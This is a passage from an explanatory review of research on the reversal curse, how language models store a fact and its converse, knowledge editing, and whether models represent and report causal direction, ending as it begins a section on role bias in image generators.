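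Seo and Lim used this kind of check to identify parents' children. The four models they tested, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, rarely named a real child when completing a phrase such as "Susana Dosamantes's child is". They therefore put each name from a list of 64 into the phrase "[name]'s parent is" and chose the name that made the given parent most probable. This method identified a correct child for 88% of parents, compared with 73% when they scored the children's names as answers to the original question and corrected for how common each name was.

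Which direction works better depends on whether the parent or the child is famous. The earlier facts were about children with their own English Wikipedia articles. Seo and Lim then collected 1,024 facts in which only the parent had an article. For these, sentences that began with the parent worked better instead. Seo and Lim suggest that writers more often make a well-known person the subject of a sentence. Lin, Fu and colleagues had likewise found in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) that reversal depends on how the training documents are structured, including whether a name comes before its description.

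Reasoning before answering helps particularly with reverse questions. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. The model could be writing down possible answers and checking each one in the direction it learned, in which case the stored facts would remain as one-sided as before.

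## Whether a repaired model stores one fact or two

Several training methods weaken the reversal curse, so a model that has seen a fact in only one order can also answer the reverse question. Such a model could use one record of the fact for both questions, or two records that training created separately. Its answers may be the same in both cases until the fact changes. If Ann sells Rex to Ben and researchers update the model's answer to "Who owns Rex?", a model with one record would also change its answer to "What does Ben own?", but a model with two could contradict itself.

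### Why hiding words restores reverse recall

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared next-token training with two methods that hide words. In masked language modelling, the model fills in hidden tokens, as masked diffusion models do. The other method keeps next-token prediction but puts a copy of the sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence, so the model has to work out the missing words as it predicts the full version.

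Each dataset contained some facts in both directions and test facts in only one. In the simplest, which had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, all but 200 facts appeared in both directions. The table shows how often the models answered reverse questions about the test facts, where the "source" is the term that came first in training:

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Next-token training with a masked copy | Source never a prediction target |
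|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0%. On the last two datasets, the gap between the masking methods may partly come from differences between the models, since the researchers used BERT-Large for one method and the much larger Gemma 3 4B for the other.

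The last column shows that masking works because it sometimes requires the model to predict the source during training. Without this, the models could not answer reverse questions, whose answer is the source. Similarly, in the original direction, a masked model that saw B in every training sentence but never had to predict it could not complete "A is related to" with B.

The repaired models had learned more than an association between two words. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they could recall the fact starting from glon, but they never answered "femp" when the researchers asked what glon are more dangerous than.

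### Distances between a fact and its reverse

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked inside the models for a single record shared by a fact and its reverse. For 20 facts, they recorded neuron activity at the point where the model produces its answer, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between these activity states. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. In the masked language model, it was about as far as the state for an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries.

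Some distance between the two states is unavoidable, however, because one has to produce B and the other A. Suppose each state is the sum of a record of the fact, (1, 0, 0), and a larger answer vector, which is (0, 3, 0) for B and (0, 0, 3) for A. The two states are then (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1, so their cosine distance is 0.9, even though they contain the same record.

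Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that the states need not match, but argue that a shared record should make them closer than the states for unrelated facts. In this example, facts with nothing in common would be at a distance of 1. An average over 20 facts could easily miss the difference between 0.9 and 1.

They also tested whether a fact and its reverse differ by a consistent vector, like the one TransE uses for a relation. They subtracted the reverse state from the forward state and trained a linear probe to distinguish the result from the difference between the states of two separate facts. With masked copies, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts, while with masked language modelling it mainly confused them with pairs of facts about the same source.

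This test cannot detect a shared record, because subtraction removes whatever the states have in common. In the example, (1, 3, 0) − (1, 0, 3) = (0, 3, −3), so the shared 1 cancels. A model could also compute converses without a constant step. In a tensor product, for instance, exchanging Ann and Rex changes the state by an amount that depends on both. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent nonlinear mapping remains possible, and they call the question of separate memories "an implementation debate". Their stronger evidence is that each direction needed its own practice.

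### Editing one direction at a time

Editing a fact is a more direct test, since an edit to one record should affect every question that uses it. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited facts in LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, two masked diffusion models. They changed weights in the early layers so that the model would give a new answer, then asked the reverse question:

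| Edit | Reverse questions, LLaDA | Reverse questions, Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, with varied masking | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The scores without an edit are above zero because the models sometimes already preferred the new answer. The forward edit succeeded about 95% of the time in the forward direction but left reverse answers almost unchanged. However, it raised scores by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream on a separate reverse test that asked for judgements.

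Guo and colleagues traced the problem to how these models look up a fact. The first attention layer adds the wording of the relation to the state at whichever name is visible, and the next eight layers use this combination to find the answer. "Ann" with "owns" is therefore a different lookup key from "Rex" with "is owned by", and a new answer stored under one key is not available under the other.

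Jeon and colleagues found more transfer in masked diffusion models. They trained one-layer models only on sequences with A before B, and the models then recovered A from B in the opposite word order 34% to 56% of the time. Comparable next-token models scored 0%. But masking had already taught the diffusion models to predict A from B, whereas the forward edit by Guo and colleagues taught only B from A, so the two studies tested different things. Together, the results suggest that masked models have an entry for each direction of prediction and can use it in more than one word order.

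*DiffER* (2026) reports that a diffusion model with near-perfect recall for questions like "Who is A's parent?" did much worse on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) compared the internal changes needed to edit 21 facts when each fact was worded differently. A measure of mismatch between these changes was 0.718 for a paraphrase and 0.829 for the converse. Much of the mismatch was therefore present even with a paraphrase.

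### Invented families and a shared structure

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, trained models in which edits did carry over. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, linked by eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. The training text stated all 36 facts about each of 500 families but left out every "father" and "mother" fact about the other 500, so a model might read that Jacob's son is Dalton but never that Dalton's father is Jacob. They then tested whether the models could supply the missing facts.

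The models had 206 million parameters and learned by ordinary next-token prediction. The researchers varied the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step and so discourages unneeded weights. They tried nine settings with three random starting points each, and all 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, every model did badly on the missing facts. At higher settings, some models were almost perfect and others still failed.

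Kim and colleagues then compared a model that scored above 98% on the missing facts with one that scored below 40%. (Guessing among the three fathers in a family would give 33%.) For each relation, they fitted a matrix that produced a bilinear score from the hidden states at two people's names. In the successful model, this probe's accuracy peaked at over 95% in layers 6 to 9 on families it had not seen. Probes that used a linear map or a constant step stayed near or below the chance level of one third. In the failed model, none of the three probes worked well. However, the bilinear probe's training and test families all came from the half with every relation stated, so its results are not direct evidence about the families with missing facts.

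The transpose of the "husband" matrix also identified wives, and the "brother" and "sister" matrices behaved the same way. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it follows almost automatically from how the researchers fitted the matrices. For each relation, they made a table with a row and a column for every person, put a 1 wherever the relation held, and found the matrix that best reproduced the table from the people's vectors.

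In these families, swapping the rows and columns of the "husband" table gives the "wife" table. Each person has the same vector in both, so if both fits use the same settings, the best "wife" matrix is the transpose of the best "husband" matrix, whatever the model has learned. Kim and colleagues did not run the transpose test on parents and children, where the converse of "father" covers both sons and daughters.

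Multiplying the matrices is a better test because the fitting method doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. A person's father is their mother's husband, so the product of the "husband" and "mother" matrices should identify fathers. The product did this with high accuracy in the successful model but not in the failed one.

Kim and colleagues changed who one person's husband was in a model by training a single layer on the new fact, and repeated this for 50 facts in each model. Almost all the edits worked, whether or not the model had overcome the reversal curse. In models that had, the edits usually carried over to related facts, including who the new husband's wife was and who the children's father was, but in the others they almost never did.

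Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over (R² = 0.939). This correlation does not show that the bilinear structure causes the carry-over, because models that had learned how the families fit together would do better on both measures than models that had not. Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the probe did best. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to reach the structure while the model is still building it.

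### One person with two representations

Wang and Sun propose that the reversal curse is a failure of binding, in this case a failure to connect different representations of one person. In their explanation, as in that of Grosse and colleagues, a model represents Tom Smith in its lower layers when it reads his name and in its upper layers when it predicts his name. If the two representations are unrelated, what the model learns about Tom as a subject does not help it produce his name as an object. The knowledge graph model that gave each entity two unrelated vectors had a similar problem.

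To test this, Wang and Sun trained ordinary transformers on facts in which each person was a single symbol with its own vector. The models saw both directions for one group of people and only one direction for another. The models then ranked the possible answers to reverse questions about the second group. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on average, where 1 means the correct answer always came first. When Wang and Sun replaced each symbol with a two-token name, like a first name and surname, accuracy fell to 0%. The models had still seen many converse pairs, so a lack of examples could not explain the failure.

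Names cause another difficulty, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. If two names activate some of the same neurons, training on one person also changes the vector for the other. Suppose the first person's name activates three neurons by (1, 1, 0) and the second person's by (0, 1, 1). When the model is trained on the second person, the change to that person's vector is proportional to the sum of the squares of the second name's activations, 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The unintended change to the first person's vector is proportional to the dot product of the two lists, 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so that vector moves half as far.

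Wang and Sun addressed the first difficulty with a network that predicts the next person's internal representation instead of their name, so that it uses the same kind of representation to read about someone and to predict them. The network learned to reverse facts, but did worse as it became deeper or as more people shared a first name or surname. Adding a memory layer that kept the names separate improved it considerably. The memory layer did not help an ordinary transformer, which suggests that inconsistent representations were the main obstacle. The design requires knowing in advance where each person's representation is, and the memory layer treats every name as belonging to a different person.

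Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, encouraged consistent representations through training alone. They built small worlds with 1,024 places, where moving left and then right returns to the start. The models learned from two-step paths but never saw some of the single moves. When the training input showed the place reached after the first step, the models learned the moves they had seen but did no better than chance on the missing ones. When the input hid that place, transformers inferred at least 93% of the missing moves.

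A simplified version shows why. Let x be the vector for a place, and let the matrices L and R represent moving left and right. If the middle place is hidden, the model must apply R to Lx, so it must be able to start the second move from the result of the first. If Lx is exactly the vector for the place on the left, moving back to the right gives RLx = x. When this holds for enough different places, RL must be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

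Suppose the model has seen a left move from place t to place s, but never the right move back. Since s = Lt, applying R gives Rs = RLt = t, which is the missing answer. If training shows the middle place, the output of L need not match the vector the model uses when it starts from that place.

Detkov and Thomson also trained four language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about renamed people. Some sentences named the middle person, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Leaving out the middle person raised accuracy on unseen successor and predecessor facts to 45%, but neither version taught the models to convert between "parent" and "child".

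A parent can have several children, so going from a child to the parent and back may lead to a sibling. In an artificial family tree where every parent had one child, a small transformer reached 99%. This fell to 63% when one parent in ten had a second child, and to 3% or less when at least three quarters did. Ownership could cause the same difficulty, because one person often owns many things. The families that Kim and colleagues invented avoided this problem because each parent had at most one son and one daughter.

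### Adding sentences that contain no new facts

Ma and colleagues found a repair that keeps the usual training method but adds sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call identity bridges because each links a name to itself. They prove that with these sentences, their one-layer transformer gives the correct reverse answer the highest score.

The proof relies on training tending to favour weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, which tends to be lower when the rows of a matrix repeat the same pattern. In a simplified case with one couple, Alice and Bob, the model has four weights, one for each link from a name it reads to a name it predicts. The identity bridges set the Alice-to-Alice and Bob-to-Bob links to 1, and the fact that Alice's husband is Bob sets the Alice-to-Bob link to 1. If the Bob-to-Alice link stays at 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. If it rises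 to 1, all four weights are equal and the norm falls to 2. Training therefore favours adding the reverse link, although no sentence states the reverse fact.

Ma and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented couples. Forward facts alone produced no correct reverse answers, and adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Accuracy rose to about 50%, both for husbands and wives and for parents and children, when the training data combined the sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with Bob's identity bridge and six copies of each forward fact. The model had learned that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, so it could apply what it knew about the wife of "Alice's husband" to Bob.

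This sentence also makes Alice a prediction target after a description of Bob, a kind of practice that Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. However, the model can also learn to repeat the name in the question and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100% for one-token names but about 10% for three-token names, which fits Wang and Sun's argument that names are part of the problem. Moderate weight decay worked best, with 55% accuracy at 0.30, compared with 12% at 0.15 and 33% at 0.45.

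### How far the results conflict

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the states that produce two answers and seem to have found two records, whereas Kim and colleagues examined the vectors for two people and seem to have found one. Neither team applied the other's test, but Kim and colleagues' successful family model would probably also have distant states for the two answers.

The training data also differed. Kim and colleagues put all the facts about a family in one document and shuffled them 1,000 times, so the models often had to predict Jacob's name after reading Dalton's, although never as Dalton's father. This may have provided some of the practice that masking provides elsewhere. Converse examples alone cannot explain why the family models succeeded, because next-token training failed on Coda-Forno and colleagues' simplest dataset, which had even more converse examples. Strong weight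 decay also mattered in the family models, and Coda-Forno and colleagues report no comparable test.

The editing results differ more sharply. Editing the forward fact did not change the reverse answer in LLaDA and Dream, which learned from ordinary text, but it usually did in the small family models that could infer converses. A transformer can therefore behave as if it stores one fact, but Kim and colleagues have not checked whether large pretrained models have the same structure.

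For facts in the weights of large models, the evidence favours the use view, because a model's ability to answer a question depends on which predictions it was trained to make. The family models show that training can also produce a shared encoding that supports converse questions, as the intrinsic view requires. Even in those models, the vectors for people may not encode the direction of the relation. The probe used the same vectors for "husband" and "wife" and distinguished the roles with a different matrix for each. The researchers fitted those matrices themselves. They suggest that attention heads perform the equivalent function inside the model, but they have not identified the heads or tested the effect of changing them.

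## How models represent and report causal direction

Causes happen before their effects, and writers often mention them first too. A model that represents only the order of mention will therefore often name the right cause. To find out whether it represents more than that, researchers have to separate three things: the order in which a text mentions two events, the order in which they happen, and which one causes the other.

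### Mention, time and cause

Connecting words can separate them. Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025), in *ExpliCa*, combined 600 pairs of English sentences with "so", "because", "then" and "after", and put each pair in both orders. The four words work as follows:

| Sentence | Mentioned first | Happens first | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee was bitter, so the child spat the coffee out. | Bitterness | Bitterness | Bitterness |
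| The child spat the coffee out because the coffee was bitter. | Spitting | Bitterness | Bitterness |
| The child drank the coffee, then the child went home. | Drinking | Drinking | None |
| The child went home after the child drank the coffee. | Going home | Drinking | None |

Native English speakers rated how acceptable each combination was, and their ratings determined the right answers. Even the best of the seven models tested struggled to reach 80% accuracy. The models tended to confuse temporal relations with causal ones, and their accuracy depended strongly on which event came first in the sentence. In some tasks, the model had to choose the missing connecting word, which requires knowledge of causes, for example that bitterness makes people spit coffee out. A wrong choice therefore doesn't show that the model failed to track a direction stated in the text.

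*Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (2026) compares texts whose sentences follow a chain of causes with texts whose sentences could come in any order. None of the texts describes events that follow one another without a causal link, so the study can't separate temporal order from causal order. The paper acknowledges that its measure might respond to any order that the content fixes.

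### What models learn from "X preceded Y"

In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B on sentences about 100 numbered events. One model was trained only on sentences that put the earlier event first, such as "event1 preceded event2", and another on the same kind of fact with the later event first, as in "event2 followed event1". The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the claims that the earlier event caused the later one, that the later event caused the earlier one, and that neither caused the other.

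The table shows how often the models chose X, the earlier event, as the cause. Guessing would give 33%:

| Wording in training | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| X preceded Y | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| Y followed X | 0% | 100% |

The training sentences stated that X happened before Y, but both models learned only which event was mentioned first. They favored whichever causal claim mentioned the events in the same order. After training on "X preceded Y", they even favored "X is caused by Y" over "Y is caused by X". Joshi and colleagues call this the position heuristic. Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters also showed it.

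The heuristic is closely related to the reversal curse. Each claim's score was the probability of its last word alone, which was always an event number. Training on "event1 preceded event2" makes "event2" more likely after "event1", which raises the score of any claim with the events in that order, whatever its verb. The models may have learned a one-way association between two numbers and nothing about causes.

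Mixing the two orders in training largely solves this problem. Even when only 10% of the sentences used the less common order, the models relied less on position. With the orders fully mixed, the 7B model correctly rejected "Y causes X" for 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

But Joshi and colleagues found that the models then committed the post hoc fallacy, concluding that X caused Y because X happened first. The models did this more often than chance, and larger models did it more than smaller ones. Training on explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others reduced the fallacy, including for pairs of events that those statements didn't cover.

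The models also failed to learn direction from sentences that implied it. "If X had not happened, Y would not have happened" is good evidence that X caused Y, but a model trained on such sentences chose X as the cause only 29% of the time. Larger models did no better than chance.

### Telling the effect first

Order also matters when the causal facts are in the prompt. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on short stories about chains of events. In one chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The reversed story began with the fundraiser and said the wine tasting had made it possible.

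GPT-4o did very well on stories that started with the first cause and worse on stories told in reverse. Neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem. Researchers who didn't know the intended causal chains reconstructed them correctly for 98 of 100 sampled stories, so the reversed stories were not ambiguous.

GPT-4o could recover the causal direction when the researchers asked for it differently. When they had it write out the whole causal chain and read the answers off the chain, accuracy was about the same for both kinds of story. When they gave it both the chain and the story, the improvement disappeared. Yamin and colleagues suggest that building the chain forces the model to reason through the events, and that seeing the story again lets it use the shortcut again.

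This fits the use view, because the model answered correctly under one procedure and incorrectly under another when given the same text. However, the experiment measured only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states already contained the direction or whether the model worked it out while writing the chain.

General knowledge interfered in a similar way. In one story, a stressful job led to a lack of sleep, which unexpectedly led to happiness. A model that relies on what usually happens will answer that the job did not lead to happiness, although the story implies that it did. GPT-4o performed poorly on stories like this but, as before, did considerably better when it wrote out the chain.

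Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, also rewrote texts to put either the cause or the effect first. Some of the six models they tested did much worse when the effect came first, especially if the text used a less explicit word such as "influence" instead of "because".

They attribute this to next-token prediction. A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of each word given all the words before it:

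P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

A causal model instead multiplies the probability of each event given its direct causes. Suppose rain makes the ground wet and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. A causal model predicts careful walking from the wet ground alone, whereas a language model also takes the word "rain" as input.

The argument shows that the two formulas differ, but not that a language model can't represent causal direction. The first formula is true of every probability distribution over texts, including one that is always consistent with causal direction. A language model that receives the word "rain" can learn to ignore it once the text has mentioned wet ground. Word order can make some causal facts harder to learn, but not impossible to represent.

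### Active and passive questions

In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) had nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, generate chains of events to explain 276 causal claims from online discussions about climate change. They then asked the models about the events in those chains, using questions that mean the same thing but name the events in opposite orders, such as "Does excessive rainfall cause flooding?" and "Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall?"

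The models labeled most of the links in their own chains as causal. When the researchers reversed the links, the models still labeled about half of them as causal. Some of these answers may be right, because the questions gave no dates that would rule out a feedback loop. For example, pollution harms trees, but losing trees can also lead to soil erosion, which pollutes water.

Answers to active and passive questions disagreed more for reversed links (0.25 to 0.51 on two measures) than for links in the original direction (0.09 to 0.24). Allein and colleagues take this as evidence of the position heuristic.

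Part of the difference could reflect how often the models said yes. If a model answered at random but said yes 90% of the time, its answers to two versions of a question would differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If it said yes half the time, they would differ in 50%. The position heuristic also predicts which wording would receive more yes answers, but the rate of disagreement doesn't show this.

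These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current ones. Some benchmarks from 2026 can identify direction errors more precisely. *METER* (2026) includes wrong options that swap the cause and effect in a passage. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which concerns faults in cloud computing, has an error category for blaming an event that came after its supposed effect, such as blaming a backup that started at 12:20 for problems that began at 12:15.

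A low score on general causal reasoning is less informative about whether a model confuses cause and effect. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 59.1 on open-ended questions about what would follow from a hypothetical change. A model could lose points there by overlooking consequences, even if it never mistook an effect for a cause.

### Causal Tongue-Tie

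A model that gives the wrong answer may not have recorded the causal direction, or it may have recorded the direction but not used it. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, argue that the second often happens. They used 80 questions from CLadder, a set of causal reasoning problems. The evidence in these 80 questions contradicts common sense. For example, a question might describe a world where smoking prevents lung cancer.

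For each question, they read the hidden state at the last token with a linear probe and through the model's own choice between "Yes" and "No". They had trained the probe only on questions whose evidence agreed with common sense. They tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

The probe was at least 96.9% accurate for every model, while the models' own answers were between 35% and 52.5% accurate. The gap was about as large in the biggest model as in the others. Ding and Zhang conclude that the hidden states encode the answer the evidence supports, but the models' stated answers revert to common sense.

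The idea that models follow common sense doesn't fit their answers well. A model that did so should do well on questions where the evidence agrees with common sense, but Qwen2.5 7B answered only 53.7% of those correctly. Two other models answered "Yes" to all 80 questions that contradicted common sense, and scored 47.5% because "Yes" was the right answer to 47.5% of them. Common sense seems to have had more influence in a separate test with simpler questions of the form "Did X cause Y?" The right answer was always "Yes", but Qwen2.5 7B usually answered "No", often with high confidence.

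### What the probe may have detected

In one of their two descriptions of their paired prompts, Ding and Zhang say the prompts differ in a word that reverses the answer, such as "cause" and "prevent". But "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking prevents cancer" both describe an effect of smoking on cancer, so a probe that distinguishes them detects the kind of effect, not the direction of causation.

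In the other description, one prompt asks whether X causes Y and its partner asks whether Y causes X. This swaps the cause and effect in the question but leaves the text unchanged. The table shows why that isn't enough, using two machine faults that could each cause the other:

| Text | Question | Answer | Cause in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump fault caused the valve fault. | Did the pump fault cause the valve fault? | Yes | Pump fault |
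| The pump fault caused the valve fault. | Did the valve fault cause the pump fault? | No | Pump fault |
| The valve fault caused the pump fault. | Did the pump fault cause the valve fault? | No | Valve fault |
| The valve fault caused the pump fault. | Did the valve fault cause the pump fault? | Yes | Valve fault |

The cause in the text is the same in the top two rows, so a probe that separates them must be detecting either the answer or the form of the question. With all four rows, researchers can distinguish a probe that detects the cause, which gives the top two rows the same label, from one that detects the answer, which gives the same label to the two rows where the answer is "Yes".

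The two accuracies also seem to come from different sets of questions. The probe's 96.9% corresponds to 155 correct out of 160, and no whole number out of 80 gives that percentage. The probe was probably tested on both the forward and the reversed version of each question, while the model's stated answers covered only 80 questions. The two accuracies are therefore not directly comparable.

Ding and Zhang controlled for memorised words by giving each combination of cause and effect a random label and training new probes on those labels. The new probes scored 64% to 69% on average, so the real probe's accuracy wasn't due only to memorisation. But the forward and reversed versions of a question always shared a random label, so the control can't show whether the real probe was only distinguishing the two versions.

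The researchers acknowledge that the probe's labels are partly confounded with the format of the question, and they rely more on a stricter test with six types of text. In some types, one event directly caused another, while in others the events had a common cause or were merely correlated. The probe classified every text correctly in Qwen2.5 14B, but the model's answers were also all correct, so this test shows no gap between what the model encodes and what it reports. Since "Yes" was the right answer for direct causes and "No" for everything else, the probe could again have been detecting the answer.

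The probes did not transfer reliably to new wordings either. Ding and Zhang wrote five versions of the questions, including one in the passive voice and one in Chinese, and trained a separate probe on each. Every probe was at least 96% accurate on its own wording, but average accuracy on the other wordings was 67%. The probe trained on the passive version scored 50% on the original, which is chance, although the probe trained on the original scored 84% on the passive version.

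The result fits neither a shared code for causes, which should have made both scores high, nor a code for the order of mention, which should have made both close to zero. There is some evidence for a more general code, since a probe trained on CLadder was 84% to 91% accurate in layer 24 on questions about nonsense words from another dataset. However, the researchers picked that layer after seeing the results, and accuracy in layer 16 was only 51% to 61%.

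A cleaner test would use all four combinations in the table, in both active and passive wordings, to separate the cause from the order of mention. Hidden states clearly reflect that order. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), for instance, found that a difference between hidden states almost exactly reversed when two facts in a text swapped places.

The test should also include texts that say one fault came before the other without causing it, and texts that say one prevented the other. Researchers would then train the probe on some wordings, test it on the rest, and compare its predictions with the model's own answers to the same questions.

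### Edits just before the output

Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model uses what the probe finds. They made three kinds of edit to Qwen2.5 7B, all in its last layer:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the subspace that best separates paired prompts | The difference between the model's outputs for the two prompts falls by 96.3% |
| Push the state along that direction | Almost no change in accuracy |
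| Replace the whole state with one from another question | 24 of 42 wrong answers become correct (57%) |

Removing a random direction had almost no effect on the difference between outputs, so the subspace the researchers removed did matter. But they had built it from the largest differences between paired states. Suppose the states for two prompts are (5, 1) and (−5, 1). Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 1) for both, so the outputs must be the same, whether that number represented the cause, the answer or the wording of the question.

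The push changed accuracy by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The experiment used 80 questions, too few to reliably detect changes smaller than about ten points, so a modest effect is still possible.

The replacement result is uninformative, though it looks like the strongest, because the edit comes after the last layer. There, the state at the final token alone determines the next word, so replacing it with the state from another question makes the model give that question's answer. Ding and Zhang took the replacement states from commonsense questions that the model had answered correctly. An edit would therefore correct an error whenever the two questions had the same right answer, even if they had nothing else in common. Random replacement states corrected 31% of the errors in this way.

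An edit in an earlier layer would be more informative, because the later layers would still have to use the edited state to produce an answer. If the edit reversed the causal direction, it should also change the answers to "What caused the valve fault?" and "What did the pump fault cause?"

Changing the answer format gave better evidence for Ding and Zhang's general idea. Qwen2.5 7B was right 26% of the time when asked a yes-or-no question about whether X caused Y, but 99% of the time when it had to choose between "X → Y" and "Y → X", labelled A and B.

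The correct option was apparently always A, so a preference for A could have raised this score. That preference is unlikely to explain the whole score, because the model was right less than 40% of the time when A was "Yes, X causes Y" and B was "No". A model can report a causal direction correctly in one format and get it wrong in another. Similarly, GPT-4o could write out a causal chain from a story but misjudge the links in it.

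### Direction from the probability of two sequences

A method from September 2026 infers causal direction without asking the model about causes. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, start with two sequences of events, such as alarms from two parts of a telephone network. They already know that one sequence caused the other, but not which. The method has three steps:

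1. Give the model sequence X followed by sequence Y, and calculate how improbable it finds them.
2. Do the same with Y followed by X.
3. Choose the order that the model finds less improbable, and treat the sequence that comes first as the cause.

In symbols, the method chooses X as the cause if

−log P(X) − log P(Y | X) < −log P(Y) − log P(X | Y)

The model might associate the symbols in a sequence with words or abbreviations, so the researchers replace the symbols with random letters and digits and average the scores over 1,111 replacements. They also repeat each sequence once, which gives the model more chance to detect its pattern.

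The method depends on the model giving different estimates for the two orders. Under any single probability distribution over pairs of sequences, P(X) × P(Y | X) and P(Y) × P(X | Y) are always equal, because both are the probability of the pair.

A small example shows how such a difference could arise. Suppose the cause is ten letters chosen at random from a, b, c and d, and the effect replaces each a or b with p and each c or d with q. Improbability can be measured in bits, where choosing one of four equally likely letters costs 2 bits and choosing one of two costs 1 bit. For a model that knows the rule:

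- If the cause comes first, it costs 10 × 2 = 20 bits. The effect is then certain and costs 0, so the total is 20.
- If the effect comes first, it costs 10 × 1 = 10 bits. Each letter of the cause is then one of two possibilities, which costs another 10, so the total is again 20.

A real model has to learn the rule from the sequences, and it may learn more easily that a always becomes p than that p could come from either a or b. If its imperfect predictions added 4 bits when the cause came first and 6 bits when the effect came first, the totals would be 24 and 26 bits, and the method would identify the correct direction.

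Prasad and colleagues tested the method on pairs of artificial sequences. For each pair, one randomly constructed machine generated the cause and another converted it into the effect. With Llama 3.2 3B, the method chose the right direction 92% of the time on average, but only 79% of the time for the shortest sequences. With GPT-2, its accuracy was 77%. When asked directly which sequence was the cause, Llama models were right 49% to 52% of the time, even with 70 billion parameters.

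They also used four sets of real monitoring data from computer systems, each with 9 to 16 pairs. The results table gives accuracies between 61% and 78%, but the paper's text gives 56% to 81%. The best of three conventional methods scored between 44% and 57%, depending on the dataset.

The method requires the model only to predict symbols, not to represent causation. The researchers infer the direction by comparing two of the model's scores, assuming that the true order is easier to predict. Any program that estimates the probability of a sequence could replace the model, and researchers have used data compression in a similar way. The large gap between the method's results and the models' answers to direct questions suggests that the models cannot report the asymmetry in their probabilities.

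Part of that asymmetry might arise because one kind of sequence is easier to predict than the other, regardless of how the two are related. This could happen in the artificial data, where different kinds of machine produced the causes and the effects. Scoring each sequence alone would show how much this contributes. The method also always labels one sequence as the cause, even when neither caused the other, as when a power cut triggers both sets of alarms.

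## Instructions whose meaning depends on who does what to whom

Some instructions fail if a model swaps the roles. "Draw a mouse chasing a cat" produces the wrong picture if the cat does the chasing. "Copy the files from A to B" can replace new files with old ones if the model copies from B to A. "Tell Ann what Bo owes her" contains two relations, so the model has to send the message to Ann and report Bo's debt, not Ann's.

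A model can get these instructions wrong for different reasons. It may not encode the direction of the relation. It may encode the direction but not use it when it draws, answers or acts, much as some models' hidden states seemed to contain causal answers that the models did not give. Or it may produce the more common version of the event instead of the one requested, because training data contain far more cats chasing mice than mice chasing cats.

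If an image model given the prompt "a mouse chasing a cat" draws the cat chasing the mouse, that picture alone can't show why. A model that has recorded only a cat, a mouse and a chase will probably draw the cat as the chaser, but a model that encoded the instruction correctly might also draw the more common scene. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need events that are about equally common both ways, and a separate test of whether the model has encoded who acts on whom.

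### Image generators and common scenes

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors that guide each step.

*Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) introduced RoleBench, a test of ten relations such as chasing, riding and feeding. Each relation has a common direction ("astronaut riding horse") and the reverse. Five generators produced 40 images for each direction. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then scored how well each image matched its own prompt and the reversed prompt.

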